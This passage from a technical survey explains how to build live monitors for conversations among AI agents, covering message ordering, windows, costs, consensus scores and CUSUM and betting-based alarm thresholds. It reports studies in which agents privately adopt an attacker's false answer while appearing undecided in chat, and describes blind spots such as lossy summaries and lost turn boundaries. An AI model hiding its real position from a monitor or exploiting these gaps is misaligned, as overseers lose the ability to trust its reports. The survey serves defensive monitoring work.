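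Lamport orders events that have the same number by an arbitrary ranking of the processes. This works well for deciding which computer may use a shared resource next. But in a debate where all the agents write at once, it always puts the same agent first, and a reader of the numbered transcript could mistake that agent for the leader.

The order in which messages reach the monitor can be even more misleading. Suppose that in a later purchase the price agent favours Birch from the start, while the compliance and delivery agents first favour Alder and then switch to Birch.

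| Message | Sent | Reached the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance agent switches to Birch | 10:00:02 | 10:00:09 |
| Delivery agent switches to Birch | 10:00:05 | 10:00:06 |

In order of arrival, the delivery agent breaks with the majority for Alder, and the compliance agent then joins a new majority for Birch. The conformity rate would therefore count the compliance agent as the one that changed its position to match the majority. But the compliance agent switched to Birch first, and its message arrived late. In order of sending, the delivery agent joined the majority, so the late message reverses which agent appears to have persuaded the other.

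Sending times may also be wrong. If the delivery agent's clock were four seconds slow, its message would be stamped 10:00:01, and the delivery agent would again appear to have moved first. Even with perfect clocks, the compliance agent could have persuaded the delivery agent only if the delivery agent read the compliance agent's message before writing its own; otherwise, the two messages were concurrent.

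Lamport gives an example of how messages can arrive out of order. One process sends a request to a central scheduler and then a message to a second process, which sends its own request when it receives the message. The second process's request can reach the scheduler first. A monitor that collects copies of messages from several machines can receive them out of order in the same way. A monitor built as a gateway avoids this problem because every message must pass through it before the recipient can read and answer it.

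### Waiting for late messages

A monitor that collects copies has to decide how long to wait for those that arrive late. *The Dataflow Model* (Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google handles this for large streams of data. It distinguishes event time, when something happened, from processing time, when the system observes it. A watermark is the system's estimate of how far it has got in event time. When the watermark reaches 10:00:05, the system treats everything from before that moment as probably received.

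Suppose the monitor in the purchase above sets its watermark two seconds behind the present. It processes the delivery agent's message at 10:00:07, when the watermark reaches 10:00:05. The compliance agent's message arrives two seconds later, too late to be processed in order. With a watermark five seconds behind, the monitor waits until 10:00:10 and gets the order right, but it can't evaluate any message until five seconds after it was sent, when fast agents may already have taken their next steps.

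Akidau and colleagues conclude that a watermark alone isn't enough, because it can run too fast, passing before all the data has arrived, or too slow, when a single delayed item holds everything back. Their system can therefore give an early result and revise it. In one example, it adds up the values from a two-minute period. It has received only a 5 when the watermark passes the end of the period, so it reports 5. When a 9 arrives late, it reports 14.

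If another program has already used the 5, a new total may not be enough, so the system can also send a retraction so that the program undoes the earlier result. A monitor can correct a chart or a score in the same way, and it can withdraw an alarm that a late message has shown to be wrong. But it can't recover the time agents spent waiting or restore a worker it shut down, so it is sensible to let early results trigger only steps that are easy to reverse.

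### Windows and summaries

When a conversation is long, the monitor's designer must decide how much of the earlier conversation it should reread at each turn. Akidau and colleagues describe the two usual ways of dividing a stream: fixed windows, such as turns 1 to 10 and then 11 to 20, and sliding windows, which overlap, such as turns 1 to 10 and then 2 to 11.

A fixed window can miss a change that crosses its boundary. If an agent objects in turn 9 and withdraws the objection in turn 12, the objection can fall in one window and the withdrawal in the next, so the monitor never evaluates them together. A ten-turn sliding window catches this case because the window that ends at turn 12 begins at turn 3. But if the withdrawal comes in turn 25, the window begins at turn 16 and no longer includes the objection.

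Both kinds can also miss gradual drift. Suppose an agent's support for Alder, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.4 over 100 turns. Within any ten turns it falls by less than 0.05, which may be smaller than the random variation in a judge model's scores. With little extra computation, the monitor can detect this drift by storing the average of the first ten turns, about 0.88, and comparing it with the average of the last ten, about 0.42.

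Akidau and colleagues also describe sessions, which end after a set period without activity. Sessions suit a message board where discussions start and stop, but too short a period can split a slow discussion in two. Moltbook's forums would need very different periods for casual and philosophical subjects.

A running summary can cover any length of time. A language model rewrites it after every turn to include the new message, but each rewrite may drop or soften something. If an unanswered objection has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each update, its chance of surviving 50 updates is about 36 per cent. "Objects to Alder" may also become "has concerns about Alder" and then "raised a minor point", so that the objection's eventual withdrawal looks unremarkable. A separate list of open objections, which the model may add to but not reword, avoids much of this.

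### The cost of rereading

Suppose a conversation has 100 turns of 200 tokens each. A judge model that reads it once at the end processes 20,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the prefix at every turn processes 200 tokens after turn 1, 400 after turn 2 and 20,000 after turn 100. For n turns of m tokens, the total is

m × n(n + 1) / 2,

or 1.01 million tokens here. Doubling the length of the conversation would roughly quadruple the cost. With a ten-turn sliding window, the first nine readings take 9,000 tokens and the other 91 take 2,000 each, for a total of 191,000.

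| What the monitor reads | Tokens over 100 turns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, once at the end | 20,000 | The chance to act |
| The prefix at every turn | 1,010,000 | Nothing for lack of text |
| The prefix at every tenth turn | 110,000 | Any change, for up to nine turns |
| Fixed windows of ten turns | 20,000 | Links across a boundary, slow drift |
| A sliding window of ten turns | 191,000 | Links over more than ten turns, slow drift |
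| A 300-token summary and the new turn | 49,700, plus 30,000 written | Whatever the summary has dropped or softened |

These figures leave out the monitor's instructions. If the instructions take 1,000 tokens, a monitor that runs at every turn reads another 100,000 in total. Providers also usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, so the summary saves less money than it would if both were priced the same.

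Caching can make rereading the whole conversation cheaper than using a sliding window. A model provider can keep the processed form of a text and reuse it when the next request begins with the same text. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation so far then has only 200 new tokens to process at each turn. Over the whole conversation, 20,000 tokens are new and 990,000 come from the cache. Prices vary, but if a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the total costs as much as 119,000 new tokens, compared with 191,000 for the sliding window. The sliding window gains little from caching because its text starts differently each time the oldest turn drops out. Rereading everything is cheaper as long as a cached token costs less than about 17 per cent as much as a new one.

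Late messages reduce the saving from caching. If the monitor inserts one in its proper place, the text changes from that point on and the model has to process the rest again. OpenTelemetry has separate attributes for tokens written to the cache and tokens read from it, but its count of input tokens includes both. An operator who looks only at that count sees 1.01 million tokens whether or not the cache is working.

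A monitor can save more tokens by rereading the prefix only when a light check finds something suspicious. If it rereads after turns 40, 60 and 80, that takes 36,000 tokens. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach for the classifiers that look for policy violations in its models' output. Running a light check on all traffic, and heavier analysis only on the small share that looked risky, cut the added computation from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent. The figure may not hold for conversations between agents, where even the light check has to compare turns, for instance to notice that an agent has changed its position.

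Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend monitoring risky uses more closely than harmless ones, and mention that network engineers often log only one packet in a thousand. Sampling individual messages at random works badly for conversations. If a company keeps each message with a one in ten chance, it keeps both a given message and its reply only one time in a hundred, so it should sample whole conversations instead. OpenTelemetry lists the operation, provider, model and server as attributes that should be available for sampling decisions when a span starts, but it does not list the conversation.

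### Holding messages or running alongside

A blocking monitor checks each message before delivering it. The recipient never sees a message that the monitor rejects, but every check delays the conversation. If the agents produce a turn every five seconds and a check takes three, 100 turns take 800 seconds instead of 500. The designers also have to decide whether the conversation stops or messages go through unchecked if the monitor crashes.

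A parallel monitor reads a copy of each message while the agents continue talking. With the same figures, the conversation still takes 500 seconds, and each verdict arrives before the next turn. If a check takes eight seconds, the next turn arrives before the verdict. A monitor that can check only one turn at a time then falls three seconds further behind with each turn, so its verdict on turn 100 arrives about five minutes after the message. Running several checks at once prevents this backlog, but each verdict still takes eight seconds.

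A system can combine the two approaches by checking discussion in parallel without delaying it and holding only actions with outside effects. In the supplier exchange, only the order in turn 7 would have to wait. This gives the monitor time to raise an alarm about turn 6 before the order goes out, but a false claim can still spread among the agents before any of them acts on it.

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor in detail. It follows a single model's written reasoning rather than a conversation, but the reasoning arrives step by step, much as messages do. The monitor treats a blank line as the end of a step. After each step, it gives a second language model the original problem, all the steps so far and a list of nine kinds of error, such as misreading the question, calculating wrongly or going round in circles. The second model returns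 a yes-or-no verdict, the kind of error, its confidence, a quotation of the faulty passage and a short explanation. If the second model reports an error, the monitor interrupts the first.

Wang and colleagues' monitor keeps every step in its context, even though they call that context a sliding window, so the amount of text it processes grows as it does for any monitor that rereads the prefix. To prevent false alarms, they instruct the second model to judge only the newest step and not to object to guesses or questions that the first model is still considering.

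The best version of the monitor found the first faulty step in 87 per cent of 450 recorded chains of reasoning that contained errors. Without the list of nine errors in its instructions, the same model found it in 63 per cent, and its success on circular reasoning fell from 94 to 2 per cent. What a monitor finds can evidently depend heavily on which errors its instructions include, and none of the nine describes an agent that gives way under pressure. The monitor raised false alarms on two of 193 sound chains (1.04 per cent).

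Wang and colleagues also ran a monitor during attacks designed to make a model give wrong answers. For one type of attack, the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 78 per cent to zero. A model that the monitor stops gives no answer, so this drop doesn't mean the model answered correctly.

In the same attack, the response took 4% longer than normal, which the paper presents as a negligible delay. But the researchers measured delays only during attacks, when the monitor cuts many responses short. Complete responses could be delayed more. According to the abstract, the monitor robustly resists attackers who adapt to it, but according to the discussion, this needs further investigation.

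A parallel monitor is most clearly useful when a model gets stuck. One attack kept a small model busy for over 428 seconds, and the monitor cut this to less than four seconds. In another case, however, the model repeated itself without producing a blank line to mark the end of a step, so the monitor treated the whole response as one step and waited for it to finish. It then recognised the loop, but quoted so much of it that it reached its own output limit before explaining the error. The monitor increased the response time from 41.92 to 50.06 seconds.

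Wang and colleagues suggest checking after a certain number of tokens, even if the step isn't finished. Messages between agents have clearer boundaries, but an agent can still spend minutes writing one, so a monitor that waits for it to end has the same weakness. Stopping that agent wouldn't stop the others, which may already be acting on its earlier messages, so the interrupt has to reach every agent that has read them.

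## Do scores given in mid-conversation measure what they claim to?

A monitor can receive every message in order, score it in time and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists who design tests call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a score measures the concept it is named after. A "consensus" score should rise because agents have come to hold the same view, not because they have become more polite, write longer messages or give an answer that their shared training would have produced anyway.

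High agreement scores can reflect politeness rather than consensus. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three agents discuss 50 political and social questions, and told the agents at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. With every reply, the agent reported how far it agreed with the argument it was answering and which option it now favoured. Depending on the committee, agents reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of friendly replies and 10 to 19 per cent of hostile ones. Yet in over 90 per cent of comparisons, an agent's last choice was the same as its first.

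A judge model that saw neither the agents' labels nor the tone instructions gave the same label as the agent for 82 to 92 per cent of replies. So the judge mostly labelled the text correctly, and the text did become warmer or colder, but a warmer tone does not mean that the agents reached consensus.

In the two-agent debates, when an agent strongly agreed with a reply that had leaned against its own view, it switched options in 55 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with at most 3 per cent when it leaned towards disagreeing with such a reply. A live score should therefore take into account what an agent is agreeing with.

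### Persuasion, deference and views the agents already shared

Suppose that in another purchase all three agents end by writing "I support Birch". The delivery agent may have found the others' evidence convincing, or it may have deferred to the majority. It may have preferred Birch before the conversation began. It may also have changed its answer just because it was asked again, since language models don't always answer the same question in the same way. To tell these cases apart when the final sentence is identical, a researcher can ask copies of the agent the question under different conditions.

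| Why the agent supports Birch | First answer, alone | Asked again, alone | After seeing the others' choices | After seeing their reasons too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It already did | Birch | Birch | Birch | Birch |
| Second thoughts | Alder | Birch | Either | Either |
| Deference | Alder | Alder | Birch | Usually Birch |
| Persuasion | Alder | Alder | Alder | Birch |

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for five copies of GPT-4o, an older model, answering multiple-choice exam questions. The copies initially disagreed on 1,040 questions, giving 5,200 cases of one agent answering one question. In 37 per cent of cases, the agent changed its answer when asked to reconsider alone. In the other 3,277, it kept its answer when alone, but in 960 of these (29 per cent) it adopted another agent's answer after seeing only the other agents' answers.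 In 487 more, it adopted another agent's answer only after reading their reasoning as well.

Agents changed their answers 2,436 times after seeing the others' answers, and a simple influence score would count all of these changes as influence. In 55 per cent of those cases, the agent also changed its answer when it was alone, though not always to the same one. The rate at which models changed their answers when alone ranged from 12 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus, so each model needs its own control. The rate also depends on how the request is worded. On another test, GPT-4o changed 9 per cent of its answers when asked to answer again and 17 per cent when asked to reconsider.

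A monitor can't assume that an agent persuaded by an argument has moved towards the truth. Of the 487 changes that required reasoning, 146 corrected an error and 166 introduced one. Of the 960 that followed bare answers, 349 corrected an error and 295 introduced one. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because the 487 come from agents that had already resisted the bare answers.

A live monitor also cannot rely on the reasons an agent gives. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) forced agents to answer after they had read the others' messages but before they had written any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answer in debate, the forced answer already matched the new one in 49 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 13 to 35 per cent when agents reconsidered alone. The new choice was therefore predictable before many of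 the agents wrote their justification.

In one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, the other agents' reasoning still accounted for 69 per cent of a message's effect, and the bare answer for the rest. The same text also had more influence when the researchers labelled it as the agent's own earlier response, and a score based on wording alone could not capture that difference.

Batra and colleagues also measured how much independent judgement survives a debate among three copies of a model. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong on the same question, the group is worth

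n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. This is 3 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds on questions that had divided them at first, debating agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters. Agents that reconsidered alone for as many rounds were worth 1.70 to 2.10. Those figures correspond to correlations of at least 0.90 in debate and at most 0.38 alone.

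The agents that worked alone had never read one another's messages, so their correlation can't come from the conversation. About 36 per cent of their initially divided groups became unanimous, compared with 94 to 99 per cent of the debating groups. A consensus score that leaves out this comparison overstates the conversation's effect, because it includes agreement that would have developed anyway.

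### Answers given in private

Agents may also hold one answer and write another. In a private vote, a researcher asks each agent for its answer in a separate call that the other agents can't see. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, ran discussions in which ten agents talked about one factual question for 16 rounds, and took a private vote after each round. In some discussions, one or three of the ten were attackers that kept asserting the same false answer.

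Without an attacker, 0.6 per cent of agents privately gave the false answer at the end. With one attacker, 45 per cent of the other agents did, and with three, 60 per cent. With three attackers, the other agents gave the false answer privately in 52 per cent of the turns that followed an attacker's message, but endorsed it in the chat in only 20 per cent. In one discussion about a painter's birthplace, an agent called Grace privately gave the attackers' answer, Orchies. In the chat, it remarked on how many participants had come across Amsterdam, the correct answer, and asked about the discrepancy. Anyone reading only the chat would probably have counted Grace as undecided.

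The false answers persisted when Huang and colleagues asked agents in private for their own view, which suggests that the agents were not simply repeating what the group had said. A second judge model labelled some of the private answers differently, which would lower the 60 per cent figure to about 58.

The text can also overstate agreement. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used questions with an intermediate step that nobody in the conversation writes. For example, naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located requires the step "Spain". Scripted participants then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. When an agent gave in, Ni and Zou examined the model's internal activity with a method that shows which words the model is close to producing.

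Ni and Zou compared how often the original step and an unrelated control ranked among the 100 most likely words. The original step did so more often in all four models, by 85 percentage points in one, 22 and 24 in two others and 3 in the fourth. The largest figure comes from few cases, because only 8 per cent of that model's agents gave in. They call what they found a represented premise and avoid calling it a belief.

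The two results are compatible because Ni and Zou's agents faced a unanimous majority, while Huang and colleagues' faced a persistent minority. Research on people suggests a similar difference, in which majorities mostly change what people say and minorities mostly change what they think. A monitor therefore can't apply one fixed correction to public agreement.

A company that runs its own agents can use private votes live, though this requires an extra call per agent per round. It should request each vote from a copy of the agent so that the answer doesn't enter the agent's own history. When Ni and Zou hid an agent's own earlier answer from it, the share that gave in rose from 8 to 89 per cent in one model. An agent that can see its recorded vote may defend a position it would otherwise have dropped.

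### Many messages, little interaction

Message counts are the easiest scores to compute live, and Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, provide the main evidence that they can mislead. They combined three archives of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, from 27 January to 17 February 2026. The archives held 800,730 posts and 3,530,443 comments by 22,651 agents. Only 5 per cent of the comments replied to another comment, and the rest appeared directly under a post. (*Fast Response or Silence* found that 9.6 per cent of comments in the first week got a reply. Both figures can't be true of the same comments, since there must be at least as many replies as comments with replies, so the agents' habits changed or the archives differ.)

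To find out whether comments had anything to do with their posts, Shekkizhar and Earle drew about 50,000 pairs of a post and a comment. They removed common words such as "the" and calculated

J = different words found in both texts / different words found in either text.

If a comment has 8 such words, its post has 20 and they share two, J is 2/26, or 0.08. To get the comment's specificity, the researchers then subtracted its average J with ten random posts. The random posts are a shuffled-reply control. A comment that fits them as well as it fits its own post is probably not a response to that post.

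By this measure, 65 per cent of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their post, but some of these were related to the post and only worded differently. In the sample, 56 per cent of comments had no words in common with their post, and an embedding model found a meaningful connection in 29 per cent of those. Word overlap therefore missed a connection in about 16 per cent of all comments, so the share of unrelated comments may be closer to half than to two-thirds.

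A score for variety would not have revealed the problem, because 67.5 per cent of agents with at least ten comments varied their text widely from post to post, which could be mistaken for engagement. Shekkizhar and Earle also found that the share of words new to a thread fell from 32 per cent in the fifteenth comment to 10 per cent in the thirtieth, which they interpret as repetition. But they give no comparable curve for human threads or for comments shuffled among posts, and new words become rarer as any text grows because the common ones have already appeared.

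Longer comments scored as more specific on both measures. Part of this difference is real, since longer comments more often referred to particular claims, but a comment of fewer than ten words also contains little text to compare. Turn 6 of the supplier exchange ("Those are fair points. I now support Alder.") shares little more than a name with the messages it answers, yet it settled the purchase.

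A judge model also sorted 2,000 comments into categories, classing 28 per cent as spam, 22 per cent as off topic and 13 per cent as substantive. The researchers had deliberately picked 500 comments with high specificity, 1,000 with zero and 500 with negative specificity, so these percentages don't describe the platform. The abstract nevertheless presents spam and off-topic content as the dominant types of comment. A second judge model chose the same category for two-thirds of a smaller sample, and the study reports no human ratings.

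The comparison with random posts is good evidence that a busy forum can contain little exchange. It is much weaker evidence about working teams, because Moltbook's agents have no common task and their owners may have told some of them to advertise. The same control would work well for teams. In a debate, a researcher could compare each agent's stance with stances from other debates on the same topic. If these are as similar as stances within one debate, the topic and the shared model explain the similarity, and the exchange adds nothing to it. This would supply the baseline that Reza's similarity scores lack.

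### Counting behaviours turn by turn

Kamoi and colleagues' comparison of real and simulated conversations shows how much a rating for a whole conversation can miss. Language models read 30 turns of a real meeting or debate and wrote the next 30. A judge model rated the human continuations 5.2 out of 10 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on human conversations scored 5.3 and 5.7, so by these ratings it appears to imitate people almost perfectly.

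When the judge instead marked every turn that showed one of ten behaviours, the trained model turned out to repeat itself and pad its turns much more than people did, with one participant after another agreeing in a word or two. GPT-5.1 was given the list of behaviours in its instructions. Its ratings were also close to the human ones (4.6 and 4.5), but its participants misunderstood one another far too often.

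Detection by turn gives more detail and also suits live use better, because each mark belongs to a particular turn. But people find the categories hard to apply, and for some behaviours their marks are unreliable. Five annotators marked 1,080 turns from 36 conversations, and Kamoi and colleagues calculated how similarly the annotators ranked the conversations by number of marks. The correlation was 0.73 for interruptions, 0.37 for repetition and almost zero for misunderstandings. For the ratings of whole conversations, it was 0.52 and 0.44.

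The judge model marked 42 turns as having unclear intent, while the annotators marked 9.8 on average. Its ranking of the conversations still correlated with theirs at 0.67. A judge like this may be good enough to compare two systems, but it would raise far too many alarms if the threshold were based on human counts.

### Cheap signals and judge models

Judge models are expensive to run on every turn, and their standards may change over time. One cheap alternative uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens as it writes. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

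H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is low when the model strongly favours one token and high when many are about equally likely. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, a small classifier uses 17 statistics, mostly from the pattern of entropy over a response, to predict how good the response is. The researchers trained it on a judge model's scores for some categories of chat and tested it on others. Its averages for the new categories correlated with the judge's at up to 0.91, but the method tracked the judge closely for only four of nine models.

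The classifier also works better for averages than for single responses. On science and mathematics questions, it could estimate the accuracy of a whole set of answers well even when it was hardly better than chance at telling which ones were wrong, because the individual errors cancelled out. Its scores can therefore help a company find out which kinds of conversation go badly, but they are a poor basis for stopping an agent at turn 6. A classifier trained on a judge's scores also learns the judge's mistakes.

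Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a measure that needs only the text. S is the conversation so far, A is one participant's response, and S′ is the other participant's next turn. The entropy H of each is its unpredictability in bits. The mutual information, MI, is the number of bits by which knowing S and A reduces the uncertainty about S′. Bi-predictability is

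P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)).

Suppose the three entropies are 4, 2 and 3 bits. If knowing the context and the response halves the uncertainty about the next turn, MI is 1.5 bits and P is 1.5/9, or 0.17. If the context and response fully determine the next turn, MI is 3 bits and P is 3/9, or 0.33. P can't exceed 0.5, because MI can't exceed either H(S′) or H(S) + H(A), and the smaller of two numbers is at most half their sum.

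The test used conversations between a small model acting as a student and three other models acting as teachers. After 30 ordinary turns, the researchers inserted disruptions of about 40 words at turns 31, 46, 61, 76 and 91. These were contradictions, changes of topic or non sequiturs, such as a remark about yesterday's sandwich. Hafez and colleagues report that P and a companion measure detected every type of disruption with every teacher, in nine trials out of nine.

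Embedding similarity and a judge model performed just as well but needed more computation, so the perfect result is probably due in large part to an easy test. The paper gives no false alarm rate for these conversations, and both a drop and a spike in P counted as detection. With only nine trials, a method that detects 72 per cent of disruptions would still catch all nine about one time in twenty.

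The formula for P is about whether one turn predicts the next, but the researchers calculated it from how often each token appears in the text, so P is probably closer to a measure of shared vocabulary. It correlated significantly with embedding similarity in 29 of 34 test conditions, but with a judge model's scores in only 15. H(S) also tends to grow as the conversation gets longer, because S contains everything written so far.

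A sandwich changes the vocabulary all at once, at a known turn and against a steady baseline. When an agent slowly gives way to the others, the subject and most of the words stay the same, and P might rise as the agents start to echo one another. Suppose P normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the monitor reacts to a change of three standard deviations, or 0.06. A remark that lowers P by 0.1 triggers the monitor immediately. A drift of 0.004 per turn takes 15 turns to trigger it, more than twice the length of the supplier exchange. The test conversations also had only two participants, so no majority could pressure either one.

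### Dating a gradual change

To test a monitor on gradual change, someone has to mark the turn where the change began, and hindsight can lead them to mark it too early. An annotator who knows that the compliance agent will give way may see the first sign in turn 4, while someone who has read only that far sees an ordinary reply. When pressure builds over several messages, there is no single correct turn to mark.

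Human annotators, like judge models, can mostly avoid this by reading only prefixes of conversations, with prefixes from sound conversations mixed in. After each prefix, they say whether an agent is giving way without good reason. Either different people should read different prefixes, or one person should read turn by turn without revising earlier answers.

Suppose eight annotators read each prefix of the supplier exchange. None sees a problem after turn 3, one does after turn 4, four do after turn 5, and all eight do after turn 6. A study could start the onset range at the first turn where at least a quarter of the annotators see the problem, and end it at the first turn where at least three-quarters do. The onset range is then turns 5 to 6, and an alarm after turn 6 has a delay of zero to one turn. This method takes more reading, since seven prefixes require 56 answers and the finished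 conversation alone would require eight.

Prefix labels show when a change becomes recognisable, which may be after it began. Private votes can get closer to the change itself. If an agent privately answers Birch after round 2 and Alder after round 3, it switched between those two votes. In the discussions that Huang and colleagues studied, ten messages fall between the votes, so this method also gives only a range. A single different answer may also be due to chance. When Hao and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same science questions three times, 22 per cent of the pairs of answers differed, so a researcher should repeat each vote before treating a new answer as a change.

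There is little evidence on whether annotators would agree about onset. In Chen and colleagues' study, experts reached an agreement of 0.64 on the step at which a run failed, but they were looking for one decisive error. Kamoi and colleagues compared only the number of marks in each conversation, so two annotators who each marked three repetitions would count as agreeing perfectly even if they had no turns in common. Neither study asked people to date a gradual change in a group, and agreement on that is likely to be lower.

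## When should a monitor raise an alarm?

Even a score that measures the right thing rises and falls from turn to turn, so a monitor needs a rule for how far, or for how long, a score must depart from normal before it raises an alarm. The obvious rule is to test each new score at the usual 5 per cent level. One such test gives a false alarm in one unchanged conversation out of twenty. But the monitor repeats the test after every turn, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 turns is

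1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994,

or 99.4 per cent. Seven tests, enough for the supplier exchange, already give a 30 per cent chance.

Neighbouring scores usually resemble each other, so false alarms cluster, and the chance of at least one is lower than if the scores were independent, though often still far too high. A crude correction divides the 5 per cent false-alarm probability among the tests. With 100 turns, each test then has a 0.05 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the chance of any false alarm in the conversation can't exceed 5 per cent, however the scores depend on one another. If scores follow a bell curve, a single score must now fall 3.3 standard deviations below normal to trigger an alarm, instead of 1.6. A group whose disagreement stayed two standard deviations below normal for thirty turns would never trigger one, although such a long run is usually strong evidence of a change. The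 correction also requires knowing the number of turns in advance.

### False alarms and delay

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes the alarm time as

τ = the first turn t at which W(Z₁, …, Z_t) > b,

where the Z's are the scores so far, W is a number calculated from them and b is the threshold. Statisticians call τ a stopping time, because the decision to stop at turn t depends only on what has happened by turn t. "Raise the alarm at the turn where disagreement is lowest" doesn't define a stopping time, since nobody can identify that turn until the conversation is over.

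The false alarm rate is the probability that a monitor raises an alarm during a sound conversation. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) controls this rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for the point where a model's text stops being faithful, instead uses the average run length, the mean number of sound steps before a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is the same at every turn, an average run length of 100 turns means a 1 per cent chance per turn. The false alarm rate is then 7 per cent in conversations of seven turns and 63 per cent in conversations of 100. Keeping the rate at 5 per cent over 100 turns would require an average run length of about 1,950 turns. The average run length suits a message board that never closes, such as the one OpenAI's agents used in July, while the rate per conversation will matter more to a company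 that reviews separate purchases.

Even a monitor with a low false alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms if few conversations go wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations go wrong, and a monitor with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent catches 16 of them. It also raises alarms in 49 of the other 980 conversations, so about three in four of its alarms are false.

Detection delay is the time from onset to alarm. With a given score, reducing false alarms usually lengthens the delay, because the monitor has to wait for more evidence, which arrives one turn at a time. A better score can reduce both false alarms and delay.

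### Adding up small changes

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up departures from normal, so that several small ones can trigger an alarm together. Suppose a monitor scores the disagreement among a group of agents from 0 to 1, and it normally runs at 0.40. The monitor ignores an average drop of up to 0.05, the allowance, and raises an alarm when the sum passes 0.50. If x_t is the disagreement at turn t, the sum is

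S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + 0.40 − x_t − 0.05), with S₀ = 0.

When disagreement is at its normal level, each turn subtracts 0.05 from the sum, but the sum can't go below zero. If disagreement falls to 0.20 and stays there, each turn adds 0.40 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The sum then goes from 0.15 to 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, crossing the alarm level at the fourth turn.

A single low score doesn't set off the alarm. One turn at 0.10 adds 0.25 to the sum, and five normal turns bring it back to zero. A lasting fall to 0.32 adds only 0.03 a turn, so the alarm goes off at the seventeenth turn. A fall to 0.36 is smaller than the allowance and, without random variation, never triggers an alarm. The sum can't go below zero, because otherwise a long heated argument would build up a negative total that could hide a later collapse.

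If the designer doubles the alarm level to 1.00, chance variation will cross it less often, but the alarm for a fall to 0.20 will come at the seventh turn instead of the fourth. The false alarm rate at either level depends on how much normal disagreement varies, so the designer has to estimate that rate by simulation or from earlier conversations.

### Betting that something has changed

An e-process comes with a limit on false alarms. It is the wealth of an imaginary bettor who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with 1 unit and bets at each turn that disagreement will be below its normal 0.40. Each turn multiplies the bettor's wealth by

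1 + λ × (0.40 − x_t),

where λ is the size of the bet, which the bettor must choose before seeing x_t. With λ at 1.5, a turn at 0.20 multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a turn at 0.60 multiplies it by 0.7. (λ can't exceed about 1.67, or a disagreement of 1 would push the wealth below zero.)

If nothing has changed, and the expected disagreement is 0.40 whatever happened before, then the expected multiplier is exactly 1. The game is fair, and no betting strategy makes a profit on average. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, then gives

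P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

For a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, the monitor raises the alarm when the bettor's wealth, which starts at 1 unit, reaches 20. If the wealth reached 20 in more than 5 per cent of unchanged conversations, a bettor who stopped at that point would end up with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5 per cent limit holds however often the monitor checks and however long the conversation lasts.

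In the following run, disagreement averages 0.40 over the first four turns and 0.20 over the next four.

| Turn | Disagreement | CUSUM | Bettor's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.21 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.66 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 2.10 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 2.80 |

CUSUM raises its alarm at turn 8. It also shows roughly when the change happened, since the sum was last at zero in turn 4. The bettor has 2.80 units by turn 8 and, if disagreement stays at 0.20, reaches 20 at turn 16, the twelfth turn after the change. Part of the extra delay comes from the bettor's guarantee on the false alarm rate, which the CUSUM level of 0.50 doesn't have. A stronger guarantee takes more turns. At a steady 0.20, a bettor with 1 unit needs nine turns for a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, twelve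 for 5 per cent and eighteen for 1 per cent.

A bettor who starts long before the change also loses money while waiting. If disagreement alternates between 0.30 and 0.50 for 100 turns, the bettor's wealth shrinks to 0.32, and the alarm then takes sixteen turns instead of twelve. E-detectors avoid this by starting a new bettor with 1 unit at every turn and tracking either the richest bettor, which gives a form of CUSUM, or the bettors' total wealth. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* that an alarm at 1/α then guarantees only an average run length of at least 1/α, so a threshold of 20 guarantees only an average of at least 20 turns before a false alarm. A guarantee of 1,950 turns needs a threshold of 1,950, which the richest bettor in the example would take 29 turns to reach.

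Zhou and colleagues also let the bettor revise its guess about what has changed, for example from the length of the texts to their subject, as long as it makes the guess before the next text arrives. In their tests on three sets of real text and images, such bettors found changes faster than monitors that looked for one fixed kind of change. The normal average comes from a calibration set, a sample from before any change. The guarantee is exact only as that set grows without limit, but sets of 30 worked well in the tests. The method assumes that the observations are independent.

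### Thresholds taken from earlier conversations

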